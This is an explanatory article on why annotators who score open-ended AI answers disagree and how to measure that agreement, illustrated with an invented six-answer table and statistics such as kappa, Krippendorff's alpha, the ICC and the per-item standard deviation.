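# Disagreement between annotators who score AI answers: how to measure it and what the spread of scores shows about the rubric

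## How people score open-ended answers, and why their scores differ

An answer from an AI model is open-ended when no single text is the correct one, such as a summary, an explanation, a piece of advice or a report for a client. Developers and researchers ask people to score these answers. People who score the same answer often disagree, and a wide disagreement can have several causes. They may have looked for different qualities because the instructions left them free to. One of them may mark everything harshly or may have misread the answer. Or they may all have understood the instructions in the same way but have different preferences.

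A program can score some answers without a human, for example by comparing the final number of an arithmetic problem with the right one. For translations and summaries, researchers long relied on metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE, which count the words and phrases that an output shares with a reference text. You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, note that such metrics require a target that can be formalized and work poorly on open-ended text. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, cite several studies that found the metrics correlated poorly with human judgments. Human scores therefore remain the reference for open-ended work, although they are slow and expensive to collect. They also vary with the evaluator's expertise, the framing of the task and the design of the instructions, according to *QQJ* (2026), a paper on the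 evaluation of generative AI.

Evaluators use the scores to compare models, but a small gap between two models means little if another panel of annotators would have reversed it. In *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional work tasks, experts from the relevant occupation ranked two or more unlabeled pieces of work. They spent over an hour on the average comparison and agreed with one another 71% of the time. The research group Epoch AI grades models' attempts at its staff's tasks by the standards it applies to employees. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported that the leading models met 65% of those requirements on average. *Reliability*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, simulates repeated evaluation runs, and disagreement between raters was the largest source of variation that an evaluator could reduce. This result only illustrates the problem,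 because the proportions in a simulation depend on its input values.

Developers also use scores to train a reward model, which predicts how people would rate an answer. They then train another AI model to produce answers that the reward model rates highly. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public dataset for this purpose, used three to five annotators per sample. If those annotators preferred clear answers to accurate ones, the reward model will learn to rate clear answers higher than accurate ones.

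AI models now do much of the scoring of other models' answers, and evaluators check these model judges against human scores. In the usual check, described in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025), evaluators collect several human ratings for each item, merge them into one "gold label" and count how often the judge matches it. *GDPval*'s automated grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time, five percentage points less than the experts agreed with one another. The check is less reliable when the instructions allow more than one correct rating, because the gold label keeps only one of them. Guerdan and colleagues had five commercial models rate toxicity, and the judge that ranked best under the usual check performed 34% worse than the one they picked with a method that allows for several correct ratings.

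### Terms and a worked example

An *item* is one model answer together with its prompt. An *annotator* is a person who scores items. The *scale* is the set of possible scores, such as the whole numbers from 1 to 5. The *rubric* is the written instructions for what to score and what each score means. Some rubrics are little more than a word, while others are detailed. For *HelpSteer* (2023), an earlier dataset in the same series, about 200 annotators worked from guidelines that defined each attribute and rating level and gave annotated examples. They first took a training course that ended with a test on 35 sample responses.

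A *criterion* is the standard an annotator actually uses to score an answer, which may differ from the one the rubric's writer intended. A rubric is ambiguous where its wording lets careful annotators apply different criteria to the same item.

In an invented example, four annotators, A, B, C and D, score six answers from 1 to 5 using a rubric whose only criterion is "quality".

| Answer | A | B | C | D | Average |
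|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.00 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3.25 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3.00 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 3.25 |
| 6 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3.00 |

A and B take "quality" to mean mainly accuracy, while C and D take it to mean mainly clarity. The two pairs therefore disagree about answer 2, which is accurate but hard to follow, and answer 3, which reads well but gets its facts wrong. Answer 1 is good on both counts and answer 4 is bad on both, so those two rows don't reveal the different criteria. The averages don't reveal them either. Answers 2 and 5 both average 3.25, although answer 2 splits the panel two against two and answer 5 has a single stray score from D, who misread it.

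In practice, someone who receives such a table doesn't know this background and must work out from the 24 numbers alone which of the following causes produced them.

### Where the spread comes from

The scores for answers 2 and 3 differ because the annotators used different criteria. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) reports a real case in which five annotators judged 30 outputs on "Scope Adherence" and could mark an output as below or above the target. One annotator marked 1 output as below the target, and another marked 13. The paper attributes the disagreement to how the annotators interpreted the rubric, and adds that the more permissive readings dominated the majority vote. But the counts alone could also come from one lenient and one harsh annotator who understood the rubric in the same way.

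Severity is the tendency to score all items lower, or higher, than other annotators do. Suppose annotator E judges as A does but takes off a point wherever the scale allows, giving scores of 4, 4, 1, 1, 3 and 2. E and A score five of the six answers differently but never rank two answers in opposite order. In *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of research on annotator disagreement, Xu and Jurgens (2026) cite evidence that leniency is associated with personality traits such as agreeableness and conscientiousness.

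An item can also be ambiguous even under a clear rubric. If a user asks how to clean a mouse and the model explains how to clean the computer device, an annotator who pictured a pet will give the answer a low score. Kraus and Kroll give a subtler example from a task in which annotators must identify evaluative religious speech: "The pure misery in these men's eyes is heartbreaking. Bless them!" The example uses a religious phrase to express an opinion that is not overtly about religion, and they expect annotators to disagree about how to label it.

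It is hard to tell an ambiguous item from an ambiguous rubric. *From Dissonance to Insights* (Xu, Santosh and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes expressions that have several meanings from cases where the annotators lack context. Two experts in human rights law marked the facts that bore on whether a state had violated a given article of the European Convention on Human Rights. Article 6 has several parts, and the experts wanted to know which part was at issue. The researchers' task did not specify this, but better instructions could. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), AI models agreed much less with a human annotator on texts that two other humans had disagreed about. The paper attributes much of this to ambiguity in "the text or codebook" (the codebook is the rubric) and does not separate the two.

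Annotators can also disagree about a text whose meaning is plain, because it falls on the line between two scores. In *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026), three trained annotators made each of 2,100 yes-or-no scoring decisions about conversations. The paper treats a two-to-one split as a sign that the conversation is on the boundary of a rubric criterion. Split decisions took nearly one standard deviation longer, which fits hesitation better than carelessness, although a vague rule would also make people hesitate.

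Slips are a common cause of disagreement. D misread answer 5 and gave it a 1, which lowers D's average across the table to 2.83, the lowest of the four. Without that answer D averages 3.2, the same as A, so a single slip can make an annotator look severe. Xu and Jurgens cite work by Abercrombie and colleagues (2025), who found that annotators gave inconsistent responses about 25% of the time across four language tasks. On that evidence, some spread would remain even if one person filled in all four columns on different days. Some of those inconsistencies will be changes of mind about close calls, and others come from tiredness or hurrying to earn more.

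Scores also differ when raters have different preferences and the rubric leaves room for them. If the rubric had asked "How much would this answer help you?", a reader who needs exact figures could give answer 2 a 5, a reader who needs a plain explanation could give it a 2, and both would have followed the instructions. Guerdan and colleagues note that raters may reasonably disagree about whether a long answer is helpful. Xu and Jurgens cite a finding that annotators' moral values shape their judgments of offensive language more strongly than their geographic or cultural background does.

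Guerdan and colleagues add a cause that lies in the format of the question. Most scoring tasks are a *forced choice*: the annotator must give exactly one score or label. The alternative is to ask for a *response set*, all the scores or labels that the annotator considers reasonable for the item. Their model of a rating has three stages. It starts from the response sets that annotators would consistently endorse if they worked carefully. Errors then alter some of these sets. Finally each annotator picks a single option from the set that is left. In symbols,

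$$O = F(E\theta^{*})$$

where $\theta^{*}$ is the distribution of careful response sets for one item, $E$ holds the probabilities of error, $F$ holds the probabilities of picking each option from a given set, and $O$ is the distribution of answers that the evaluator records.

Suppose 100 people answer "Is this explanation clear?" and 50 say yes. Half may find it plainly clear and half plainly unclear, or all 100 may think either answer is defensible and choose at random. The evaluator records a 50–50 split in both cases, and only response sets would distinguish them. For simplicity, the model assumes that all annotators share the same error rates and habits of choosing, so it cannot represent a panel with one careless member.

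### Three readings of disagreement

Researchers who meet a row such as 5, 4, 2, 2 part ways over what to do with it.

Many people treat disagreement between annotators as error. They assume that each item has one true score, which annotators perceive imperfectly, and they try to recover it. The simplest method is a majority vote. A more refined method, which Dawid and Skene published in 1979, estimates the true labels and each annotator's error rates together. It starts with provisional labels, uses them to estimate how often each annotator makes each kind of error, and then uses those error rates to improve the labels. It repeats these two steps until the estimates stabilize.

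People who build training data use the same idea as a filter. *HelpSteer3-Preference* kept the three annotations that agreed most with one another. If even those three differed by more than two points, it left the sample out of reward-model training because it considered the task too subjective or thought annotators had missed something important. Applied to the scores in the table, the rule works well on answer 5, where it discards D's slip and keeps 4, 4, 4. On answer 2, it discards A's 5 and keeps 4, 2, 2. The average drops from 3.25 to 2.67, and two of the three remaining scores come from annotators who score by clarity. Answer 3 is excluded from training because any three of its scores span at least three points. People who filter this way know that they lose some information. *HelpSteer2* (2024), which also kept the three most similar annotations, acknowledges that differences can come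 from subjectivity or individual preference as well as from misunderstanding. The threshold was a compromise between keeping more data and reducing noise.

Other researchers argue that when careful people apply the same rubric and reach different scores, the rubric has a gap that someone should fix. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), two people sorted model answers with a five-level rubric and agreed on 68% of them, for a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.54. The paper calls the unreliable boundary between levels "a property of the rubric, not of the annotators", and bases its figures on a simpler two-way distinction. Two annotators are too few to establish that the rubric was at fault, since one of them may just have been stricter about what counts as a correction.

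*SCICONVBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of how models clarify scientific tasks in conversation, reports revising its rubric after a trial. An annotator scored five trial cases, and the researchers compared the results with scores they had agreed on beforehand. Where the scores differed, the researchers kept their own and tightened the rubric's wording. The annotator still flagged five cases in the main round as ambiguous under the rubric. Because only one person did the scoring, the study can't show whether the new wording would bring two people's scores closer together. In the invented case, the obvious repair is to ask annotators to score accuracy and clarity separately. If the rubric is at fault, this should remove most of the spread on answers 2 and 3, but D would still misread answer 5 under any wording.

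A growing group of researchers wants to keep disagreement as a source of information about people. Xu and Jurgens trace this position, called *perspectivism*, through work that questions whether a single true label exists. Its supporters object that a majority vote erases minority views, and that experts may be in the minority. They build models that predict each annotator's score, or the whole distribution of scores, instead of a single label. For answer 2, they would record that some readers give it 5 or 4 and others give it 2, because they would regard the average of 3.25 as not describing any reader's view.

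Kraus and Kroll also distrust high agreement as a goal. They retell a story about UCLA researchers who worked hard to get annotators to agree on how violent television programs were. The annotators did agree, but they rated *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category of violence as *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a crime series. The rules were strict enough to make everyone give the same score, but the scores no longer measured what viewers mean by violence.

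But Kraus and Kroll do not want to keep every disagreement. Even subjective tasks contain errors, and they count lapses of attention and unclear guidelines as noise to be fixed. They think the task determines how much of the remaining disagreement is worth keeping. Counting how often the name "Susan" occurs in a document has one right answer. Saying what a blurred image shows allows some reasonable disagreement, and identifying sexist language draws on the annotator's own experience and beliefs. Scoring the "quality" of an AI answer combines these kinds of judgment, since a date in it is right or wrong, but whether a paragraph is clear depends partly on the reader.

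## Agreement statistics for a whole set of scores

The simplest way to measure agreement is to count matches. In the six-answer table, A and B gave the same score to answers 1, 4 and 5, so their percent agreement is 50%. Four annotators form six pairs on each answer, or 36 pairs over the whole table. Fourteen of those pairs match, so the panel's percent agreement is 39%.

Percent agreement is hard to compare across tasks because some matches happen by chance, and the share that do varies from task to task. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, explain that this share depends on how many labels there are and how often each is used. Two people who choose at random between two labels agree half the time, but with three labels they agree only a third of the time. If two people each give one label to a random 95% of items and a second label to the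 rest, they agree on 90.5% of all items on average.

*Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) includes an example in which two observers label ten items 0 or 1 and match on six. Because 14 of their 20 labels are zeros, labels paired at random from that pool would match 56% of the time. The observers' agreement is therefore barely above chance, and Krippendorff's alpha for the pair is 0.095.

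### Correcting for chance

Most agreement coefficients measure how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the annotators achieved. For two annotators, Cohen's kappa is

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},\qquad p_e=\sum_c p_A(c)\,p_B(c)$$

where $p_o$ is the observed share of matches, $p_A(c)$ is the share of items to which A gave score $c$, and $p_e$ is the share of matches to expect if both people kept their usual mix of scores but assigned them blindly. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and a negative value means less than chance.

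In the table, A gave two 5s and one each of 4, 3, 2 and 1. B gave one 5, three 4s and two 1s. Expected agreement is (2×1 + 1×3 + 1×2)/36, or 0.194, and kappa is (0.5 − 0.194)/(1 − 0.194), or 0.38.

Cohen's kappa suits labels with no order, such as types of error. It can mislead on a scale from 1 to 5 because it treats a 4 and a 5 as just as large a disagreement as a 1 and a 5. A and C give the same score to four of the six answers, so their kappa is 0.59, compared with 0.38 for A and B. But A and B both score by accuracy and never differ by more than one point, while A and C score by different criteria and are two or three points apart when they disagree.

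*Weighted kappa* makes larger gaps cost more. The usual weighting for scores is quadratic, so a three-point gap counts nine times as much as a one-point gap. If $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the two scores for item $i$, and there are $n$ items, then

$$\kappa_w=1-\frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (a_i-b_i)^2}{\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_i\sum_j (a_i-b_j)^2}$$

The numerator is the average squared gap between the two annotators' scores for the same item. The denominator is the average squared gap across all pairings of a score from one annotator with a score from the other. For A and B these are 0.50 and 4.72, and subtracting their ratio from 1 gives 0.89. For A and C they are 2.17 and 4.06, which gives 0.47. A and B, who share a criterion, now have the higher agreement.

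Squaring the gaps treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5. The Stanford AIMS Lab considers this assumption usually defensible when a scale has at least five roughly evenly spaced categories.

### Larger panels and missing scores

Fleiss' kappa extends chance correction to any number of annotators, provided that every item has the same number of scores. If $k$ annotators score each item and $n_{ic}$ of them give item $i$ the score $c$, the share of matching pairs on that item is

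$$P_i=\frac{1}{k(k-1)}\sum_c n_{ic}(n_{ic}-1)$$

The coefficient is then

$$\kappa_F=\frac{\bar P-P_e}{1-P_e},\qquad P_e=\sum_c p_c^2$$

where $\bar P$ is the mean of the $P_i$ and $p_c$ is the share of all scores equal to $c$. For the table, $\bar P$ is 0.389, $P_e$ is 0.219 and Fleiss' kappa is 0.22. Like Cohen's kappa, it ignores the size of the gaps.

Fleiss' kappa calculates expected chance agreement from all annotators' scores pooled together, whereas Cohen's kappa uses each annotator's own mix of scores, so Fleiss' kappa is not an exact extension of Cohen's to more annotators. Artstein and Poesio recommend the pooled method when the aim is to learn whether other annotators could reproduce the scores from the same instructions, which is the relevant aim when testing a rubric. The choice seldom matters much. In one of their studies, with 18 annotators, switching between the two methods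 never changed the result beyond the third decimal place.

Another way to measure agreement across a panel is to average the weighted kappas of all its pairs. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* reports this average together with Fleiss' kappa. Its annotators were also given five questions twice, to measure how well each person agreed with themselves. In the six-answer table, the average weighted kappa is 0.38, but the pairs range from −0.12 for B and D to 0.89 for A and B.

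Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of annotators, takes account of the size of the gaps and tolerates missing scores. It compares observed disagreement with the disagreement to expect by chance:

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

For numerical scores, both terms are average squared differences. If item $u$ has $m_u$ scores $x_{u1}, x_{u2}, \dots$, and there are $N$ scores in all, then

$$D_o=\frac{1}{N}\sum_u\frac{1}{m_u-1}\sum_{i\neq j}(x_{ui}-x_{uj})^2,\qquad D_e=\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{s\neq t}(x_s-x_t)^2$$

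$D_o$ compares scores only within an item, while $D_e$ compares every pair of scores in the table, regardless of item. In the six-answer table, $D_o$ is 2.917 and $D_e$ is 4.750, so alpha is about 0.39. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) applied this version of alpha to AI models' scores from 1 to 5.

Other versions of alpha replace the squared difference with a different measure of distance. Krippendorff calculates several versions for one data set, in which four observers use values from 1 to 5. Alpha is 0.743 if the values are treated only as names, 0.815 if they are treated as ranks and 0.849 if they are treated as evenly spaced numbers. A reported alpha therefore means little unless the paper names the version. Seven of the 48 values in his example are missing. The formula uses the pairs that remain and leaves out any item with only one score, since that score has nothing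 to be compared with.

Evaluators should treat a score as missing only when the annotator made no judgment. *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), a study of how AI models and people diagnose students' mistakes in mathematics tutoring, kept "Not Applicable" as an ordinary label. Deciding that a transcript doesn't contain enough evidence is a judgment too. Deleting these entries also deletes disagreements about when the rubric applies.

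### Alpha as a ratio of variances

Alpha for numerical scores has a simpler form. The average squared difference between two scores in a group is twice the group's variance, so the twos cancel. When every item has the same number of scores,

$$\alpha=1-\frac{\text{mean per-item variance}}{\text{variance of all scores}}$$

With the usual divisor of one less than the number of scores, the six answers have variances of 0, 2.25, 3.33, 0.25, 2.25 and 0.67. Their mean is 1.458. The variance of all 24 scores around their overall average of 3.125 is 2.375. Alpha is therefore 1 − 1.458/2.375, or 0.386, the same value as before.

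In this form it is easy to see what a single slip costs. If D had skipped answer 5 instead of misreading it, alpha for the remaining 23 scores would be 0.50. (With a gap in the table, each item's variance counts in proportion to its number of scores.)

### The intraclass correlation, for one annotator and for an average

The *intraclass correlation*, or ICC, also compares variances. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, describe it as the variance of interest divided by the total variance. Here the variance of interest comes from real differences between the answers. *Robust Permutation Test of Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Assessing Agreement* gives the usual model for a panel in which everyone scores everything:

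$$x_{ij}=\mu+s_i+r_j+e_{ij}$$

The score that annotator $j$ gives answer $i$ is the overall mean $\mu$, plus the amount $s_i$ by which the answer is better or worse than average, plus the annotator's general leniency or severity $r_j$, plus a remainder $e_{ij}$. If $\sigma_s^2$, $\sigma_r^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$ are the variances of these parts, the ICC for one annotator's scores and for the average of $k$ annotators is

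$$\text{ICC}_1=\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2+\sigma_r^2+\sigma_e^2},\qquad \text{ICC}_k=\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2+(\sigma_r^2+\sigma_e^2)/k}$$

Evaluators estimate both from three "mean squares". $M_s$ is $k$ times the variance of the answers' averages, and $M_r$ is $n$ times the variance of the annotators' averages. $M_e$ measures the scatter that remains after subtracting both sets of averages: it is the sum of the squared remainders divided by $(n-1)(k-1)$. The estimates are

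$$\text{ICC}_1=\frac{M_s-M_e}{M_s+(k-1)M_e+\frac{k}{n}(M_r-M_e)},\qquad \text{ICC}_k=\frac{M_s-M_e}{M_s+\frac{1}{n}(M_r-M_e)}$$

For the table, $M_s$ is 5.675, $M_r$ is 0.264 and $M_e$ is 1.697, with four annotators and six answers. The single-annotator ICC is 3.978/9.811, or about 0.41. The four-annotator ICC is 3.978/5.436, or about 0.73.

The first of these is close to alpha because the two come from models of the same type. *krippendorffsalpha*, a paper on software for calculating alpha, shows that alpha with squared differences comes from a slightly simpler model, without a term for severity. Stanford AIMS Lab notes that quadratic kappa also estimates an intraclass correlation. The three coefficients are therefore closely related on numerical scores, and reporting all of them does not provide three independent pieces of evidence.

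The 0.73 is much higher than the 0.41, although both come from the same 24 scores, because it describes the average of four annotators' scores and the 0.41 describes a single score. In the estimates above, differences between answers contribute a variance of 0.994, and everything else contributes 1.458, which is the mean per-item variance. A single annotator's score includes all of that unwanted variance. Averaging four annotators' scores partly cancels their departures from the answer's general level, which reduces the unwanted variance to a quarter, 0.365. The differences between answers don't shrink, because all four annotators scored the same answers. So the average can be fairly reliable even when individual annotators disagree a good deal.

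"Reliable" here means that another four annotators from the same pool would tend to put the answers in a similar order. Much of that reliability comes from answer 1, which everyone liked, and answer 4, which no one liked. The panel can't separate the other four answers, because their averages are all either 3.00 or 3.25 and the typical error in an average of four scores is 0.60 points (the square root of 0.365).

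The Spearman–Brown formula, which Stanford AIMS Lab uses to show how longer tests become more reliable, also predicts the effect of a larger panel:

$$\rho_K=\frac{K\rho}{1+(K-1)\rho}$$

If the ICC for a single annotator is 0.41, an evaluator would need 14 annotators for the ICC of their average score to pass 0.90. Those annotators would still disagree about whether "quality" means accuracy or clarity, and their average would be a stable mixture of both criteria, in proportions that depend on who was in the pool. That may be enough for ranking models, but the single-annotator ICC is better evidence about the rubric. A paper that reports only "the ICC" should state whether the figure is for a single annotator or for the average.

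There is a further choice between *absolute agreement* and *consistency*. The 0.41 measures absolute agreement, so it counts a difference in severity as disagreement. The consistency version leaves severity out:

$$\text{ICC}_C=\frac{M_s-M_e}{M_s+(k-1)M_e}$$

Liljequist and colleagues advise calculating both consistency and absolute agreement, together with the older one-way version, which has no term for annotator severity. If consistency is clearly higher than absolute agreement, some annotators are systematically harsher than others. The table shows no sign of this, with values of 0.37 for consistency, 0.41 for absolute agreement and 0.42 for the one-way version.

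| Coefficient | Suited to | Annotators | Missing scores | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | Labels | Two, or all pairs in a panel | Yes, if pairs remain | 39% |
| Cohen's kappa | Labels | Two | No | 0.38 (A and B) |
| Quadratic kappa | Ordered, evenly spaced scores | Two | No | 0.89 (A and B) |
| Fleiss' kappa | Labels | Any number, equal for each item | No | 0.22 |
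| Krippendorff's alpha, squared differences | Evenly spaced scores | Any number | Yes | 0.39 |
| ICC, one annotator | Evenly spaced scores | Any number, all scoring every item | No | 0.41 |
| ICC, average of four | Evenly spaced scores | Any number, all scoring every item | No | 0.73 |

### Answers of similar quality

Alpha divides by the variance of all scores, so it depends on which answers the evaluator chose as well as on how the annotators scored them. Suppose answer 1 had been mediocre and all four annotators had given it a 3 instead of a 5, while answer 4 had been better and had scored 3, 3, 3 and 4 instead of 1, 1, 1 and 2, with all other scores unchanged.

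| Scores for answers 1 and 4 | Mean per-item variance | Variance of all scores | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5, 5 and 1, 1, 1, 2 (original) | 1.458 | 2.375 | 0.39 |
| 4, 4, 4, 4 and 2, 2, 2, 3 | 1.458 | 1.418 | −0.03 |
| 3, 3, 3, 3 and 3, 3, 3, 4 | 1.458 | 1.158 | −0.26 |

The annotators differ on every answer by exactly as much as before, so percent agreement stays at 39%. But alpha falls from 0.39 to below zero, because the answers' average scores now all lie between 3.00 and 3.25 and the only variation left comes from the annotators' differences. The ICC falls for the same reason. Adding two answers to the original table, one that everyone scores 5 and one that everyone scores 1, raises alpha to 0.61 without any change in how the annotators read the rubric.

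The low values correctly reflect that these annotators can't reliably rank six such similar answers, but they are a poor guide to how clear the rubric's wording is. If a team uses an old rubric to score last year's answers, which varied in quality, and a new one to score this year's uniformly decent answers, alpha may fall even if the new rubric is clearer. For a fair comparison, annotators need to score the same answers with both rubrics, and the team needs to report the mean per-item variance along with alpha.

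### When one label dominates

Kappa has the same weakness with labels. If nearly every item gets the same label, expected agreement is already close to 100%, and a few disagreements can bring observed agreement down to that level, which makes kappa zero. Artstein (2012) gives an extreme case in which two annotators agree on 99% of items and kappa is about −0.005. Each annotator uses the rare label for one item in 200, and they never use it for the same item.

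Kappa can be exactly zero even when two annotators agree on most items. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study that uses social media comments to track harms from AI, two annotators checked samples of an automated system's output and judged most of it correct. In some samples, one annotator chose the common label every time, and kappa was 0.000 despite high observed agreement. If one annotator always chooses "correct", the two agree exactly as often as the other chooses "correct", which is also the agreement expected by chance, so kappa is zero.

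Researchers disagree about whether this is a fault. *Move Fast and Mend Things* treats the low kappas as a known paradox and also reports Gwet's AC<sub>1</sub>, a coefficient that assumes little chance agreement when one label dominates. Artstein and Poesio defend the low values because they take reliability to mean the ability to tell categories apart, and an annotator who gives every item the common label hasn't shown that ability. They also show that, when one label is rare, kappa roughly equals the share of one annotator's rare labels that the other annotator also gave.

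Suppose two annotators check 100 answers for harmful content, and each flags three. If they share two flags, they agree on 98% of the answers and kappa is 0.66. If they share only one, they agree on 96% and kappa is 0.31. Kappa depends mainly on the flags, which is appropriate because the check is meant to find harmful content, but one fewer shared flag lowers it by about a third of the range from 0 to 1. AC<sub>1</sub> can be too insensitive to rare labels. In Artstein's case it would be about 0.99, although the annotators never agreed on the rare label.

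Skewed labels are common in evaluations of AI. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement alongside alpha and kappa because in some settings model judges almost always answered "no" when asked whether a response was a refusal. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) compared three AI models as evaluators and found an average kappa of only 0.118. In one category, percent agreement was high but kappa was low because the labels were so unbalanced. In such cases, the most useful addition to the coefficient is a count of how many items each annotator gave the rare label and how many of those items they had in common.

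### Cut-offs

Papers often convert an agreement coefficient into a verbal rating. The best-known scale comes from Landis and Koch, who in 1977 called values up to 0.20 slight, up to 0.40 fair, up to 0.60 moderate, up to 0.80 substantial and anything higher almost perfect. Medical researchers adopted the scale, although Landis and Koch offered no evidence for its boundaries.

Krippendorff's cut-offs come from content analysis, where researchers code texts to draw conclusions from them. In 1980 he proposed relying on values above 0.80 and drawing only tentative conclusions from those between 0.67 and 0.80. Carletta introduced the rule to computational linguistics in 1996. Artstein and Poesio describe how researchers in that field then tried hard to reach 0.80, and point out that Krippendorff had called his lower boundary "highly tentative and cautious". By 2004 he considered 0.80 a low minimum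 for any serious purpose.

Current papers still use different thresholds for agreement. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* calls 0.60 an industry standard for strong agreement but notes that many texts set the threshold at 0.80. *Agreement Is Not Validity* chose 0.70 in advance, following earlier work in its field, and states that this threshold isn't universal.

The example shows that these verdicts deserve little weight. For the same six pairs of scores, A and B have "fair" agreement by plain kappa and "almost perfect" agreement by quadratic kappa. The panel's alpha of 0.39 is "fair" by Landis and Koch's scale and unusable by Krippendorff's, and it drops below the bottom of both scales when the answers become more alike. Liljequist and colleagues say that whether an ICC is good enough should depend on its intended use, which seems right. A panel that only has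 to pick out the worst tenth of answers can tolerate more disagreement than one that has to decide between two models of similar quality.

A cut-off also hides how uncertain the coefficient is. With only six answers, the 95% confidence interval for the one-way ICC of 0.42 runs from about 0.04 to 0.86 if the scores are roughly normal, so the true agreement could be anywhere from near chance to high. Showing that agreement is better than chance doesn't help much, because agreement barely above chance isn't good enough. For alpha and kappa, researchers usually get an interval by bootstrapping, which means they repeatedly resample the items with replacement and recalculate the coefficient. *Agreement Is Not Validity* did this 1,000 times.

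### Which answers, and which kind of disagreement

Annotators can agree closely even when the rubric is unclear. Artstein and Poesio note that long-term collaborators may agree because they know what the research is for, not because they follow the written instructions. Annotators who discuss hard cases before scoring will also agree more, and two people who share a prejudice can agree on a wrong score. For these reasons, Krippendorff asks for at least three annotators who work independently of each other and follow instructions fixed in advance.

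Low agreement is just as hard to interpret. Alpha and Fleiss' kappa don't depend on who gave which score, so rearranging the scores within each row of the table changes neither coefficient. If the highest score in each row always came from A, the next from B, then C, then D, their averages would be 4.17, 3.50, 2.83 and 2.00, and the obvious explanation would be that D marks harshly and A leniently. Alpha would still be 0.39. In the original table, where the annotators' averages are close together, the main cause is the difference in criteria. Clearer wording in the rubric might fix that difference but would do little about a harsh marker.

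Comparing the ICC for absolute agreement with the ICC for consistency separates these cases. In the rearranged table they are 0.46 and 0.63, a gap that the original table lacks. The comparison doesn't show why the annotators order the answers differently once differences in severity are accounted for.

Whether disagreements follow a pattern also matters for training. Artstein and Poesio report simulations by Reidsma and Carletta in which agreement coefficients were poor predictors of how well a machine-learning system would learn from the labels. Systems could learn from very noisy labels if the noise had no pattern. Even labels with high agreement caused problems when the disagreements followed a pattern that the system could learn, such as one annotator's habit.

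A coefficient for the whole set also doesn't show which answers the annotators disagreed on. Answers 2, 3 and 5 account for 90% of the summed per-item variance in the table. Answers 2 and 5 each contribute 2.25, although the annotators split over criteria on one and a single misreading caused the spread on the other. The mean variance would still be 1.458 if the disagreement were spread evenly over all six answers. An evaluator has to calculate the spread for each answer to find the ones that divided the annotators.

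## What the standard deviation of one item's scores can show

The *per-item standard deviation* measures how widely different annotators' scores for one answer are spread. If $k$ annotators give an answer the scores $x_1,\dots,x_k$, with mean $u$, then

$$s=\sqrt{\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j}(x_{j}-u)^2}$$

The divisor is $k-1$ rather than $k$ because a few scores lie closer to their own mean than to the mean that a very large panel would produce. For answer 2 in the example, the scores 5, 4, 2 and 2 differ from their mean of 3.25 by 1.75, 0.75, −1.25 and −1.25. The squares of these differences add up to 6.75. Dividing by $k-1 = 3$ gives 2.25, and the square root of that is 1.50.

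| Answer | Scores from A, B, C, D | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 5, 4, 2, 2 | 3.25 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 2, 1, 4, 5 | 3.00 | 1.83 |
| 4 | 1, 1, 1, 2 | 1.25 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 4, 4, 4, 1 | 3.25 | 1.50 |
| 6 | 3, 4, 3, 2 | 3.00 | 0.82 |

Answers 2 and 5 have the same mean and standard deviation, so an evaluator has to look at the individual scores to tell the split panel from D's slip. *Fundamental advantages of considering quality of experience distributions over mean opinion scores* (Seufert, 2019) recommends reporting how many people chose each score. The counts for scores 1 to 5 are 0, 2, 0, 1, 1 for answer 2 and 1, 0, 0, 3, 0 for answer 5.

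Even the full scores don't show why the annotators disagreed. If D had been the only annotator to notice an invented citation in answer 5, the row would still be 4, 4, 4, 1, and D's score would be the best of the four. Two lenient and two harsh annotators could also give 5, 4, 2, 2 while using the same criterion. An evaluator needs the annotators' reasons, or their scores for other answers, to tell which explanation is right.

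### The highest and lowest possible spread

On a scale with two ends, the mean limits how far apart the scores can be. Let $L$ be the lowest possible score and $H$ the highest. Every score $x$ lies between them, so $(x-L)(H-x)$ is never negative. Multiplying this out gives

$$x^2\le (L+H)x-LH$$

Averaging both sides over the annotators turns $x$ into the mean $u$. Subtracting $u^2$ from both sides then leaves the variance on the left:

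$$\text{variance}\le (L+H)u-LH-u^2=(u-L)(H-u)$$

The variance here is the version that divides by $k$. It reaches this ceiling only when every score is at one end of the scale or the other. On a scale from 1 to 5, the ceiling is 4 when the mean is 3, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 2. It falls to 0.94 when the mean is 1.25 and to zero at either end. (Dividing by $k-1$ gives slightly larger figures, so four annotators who score 5, 5, 1 and 1 have a standard deviation of 2.31.)

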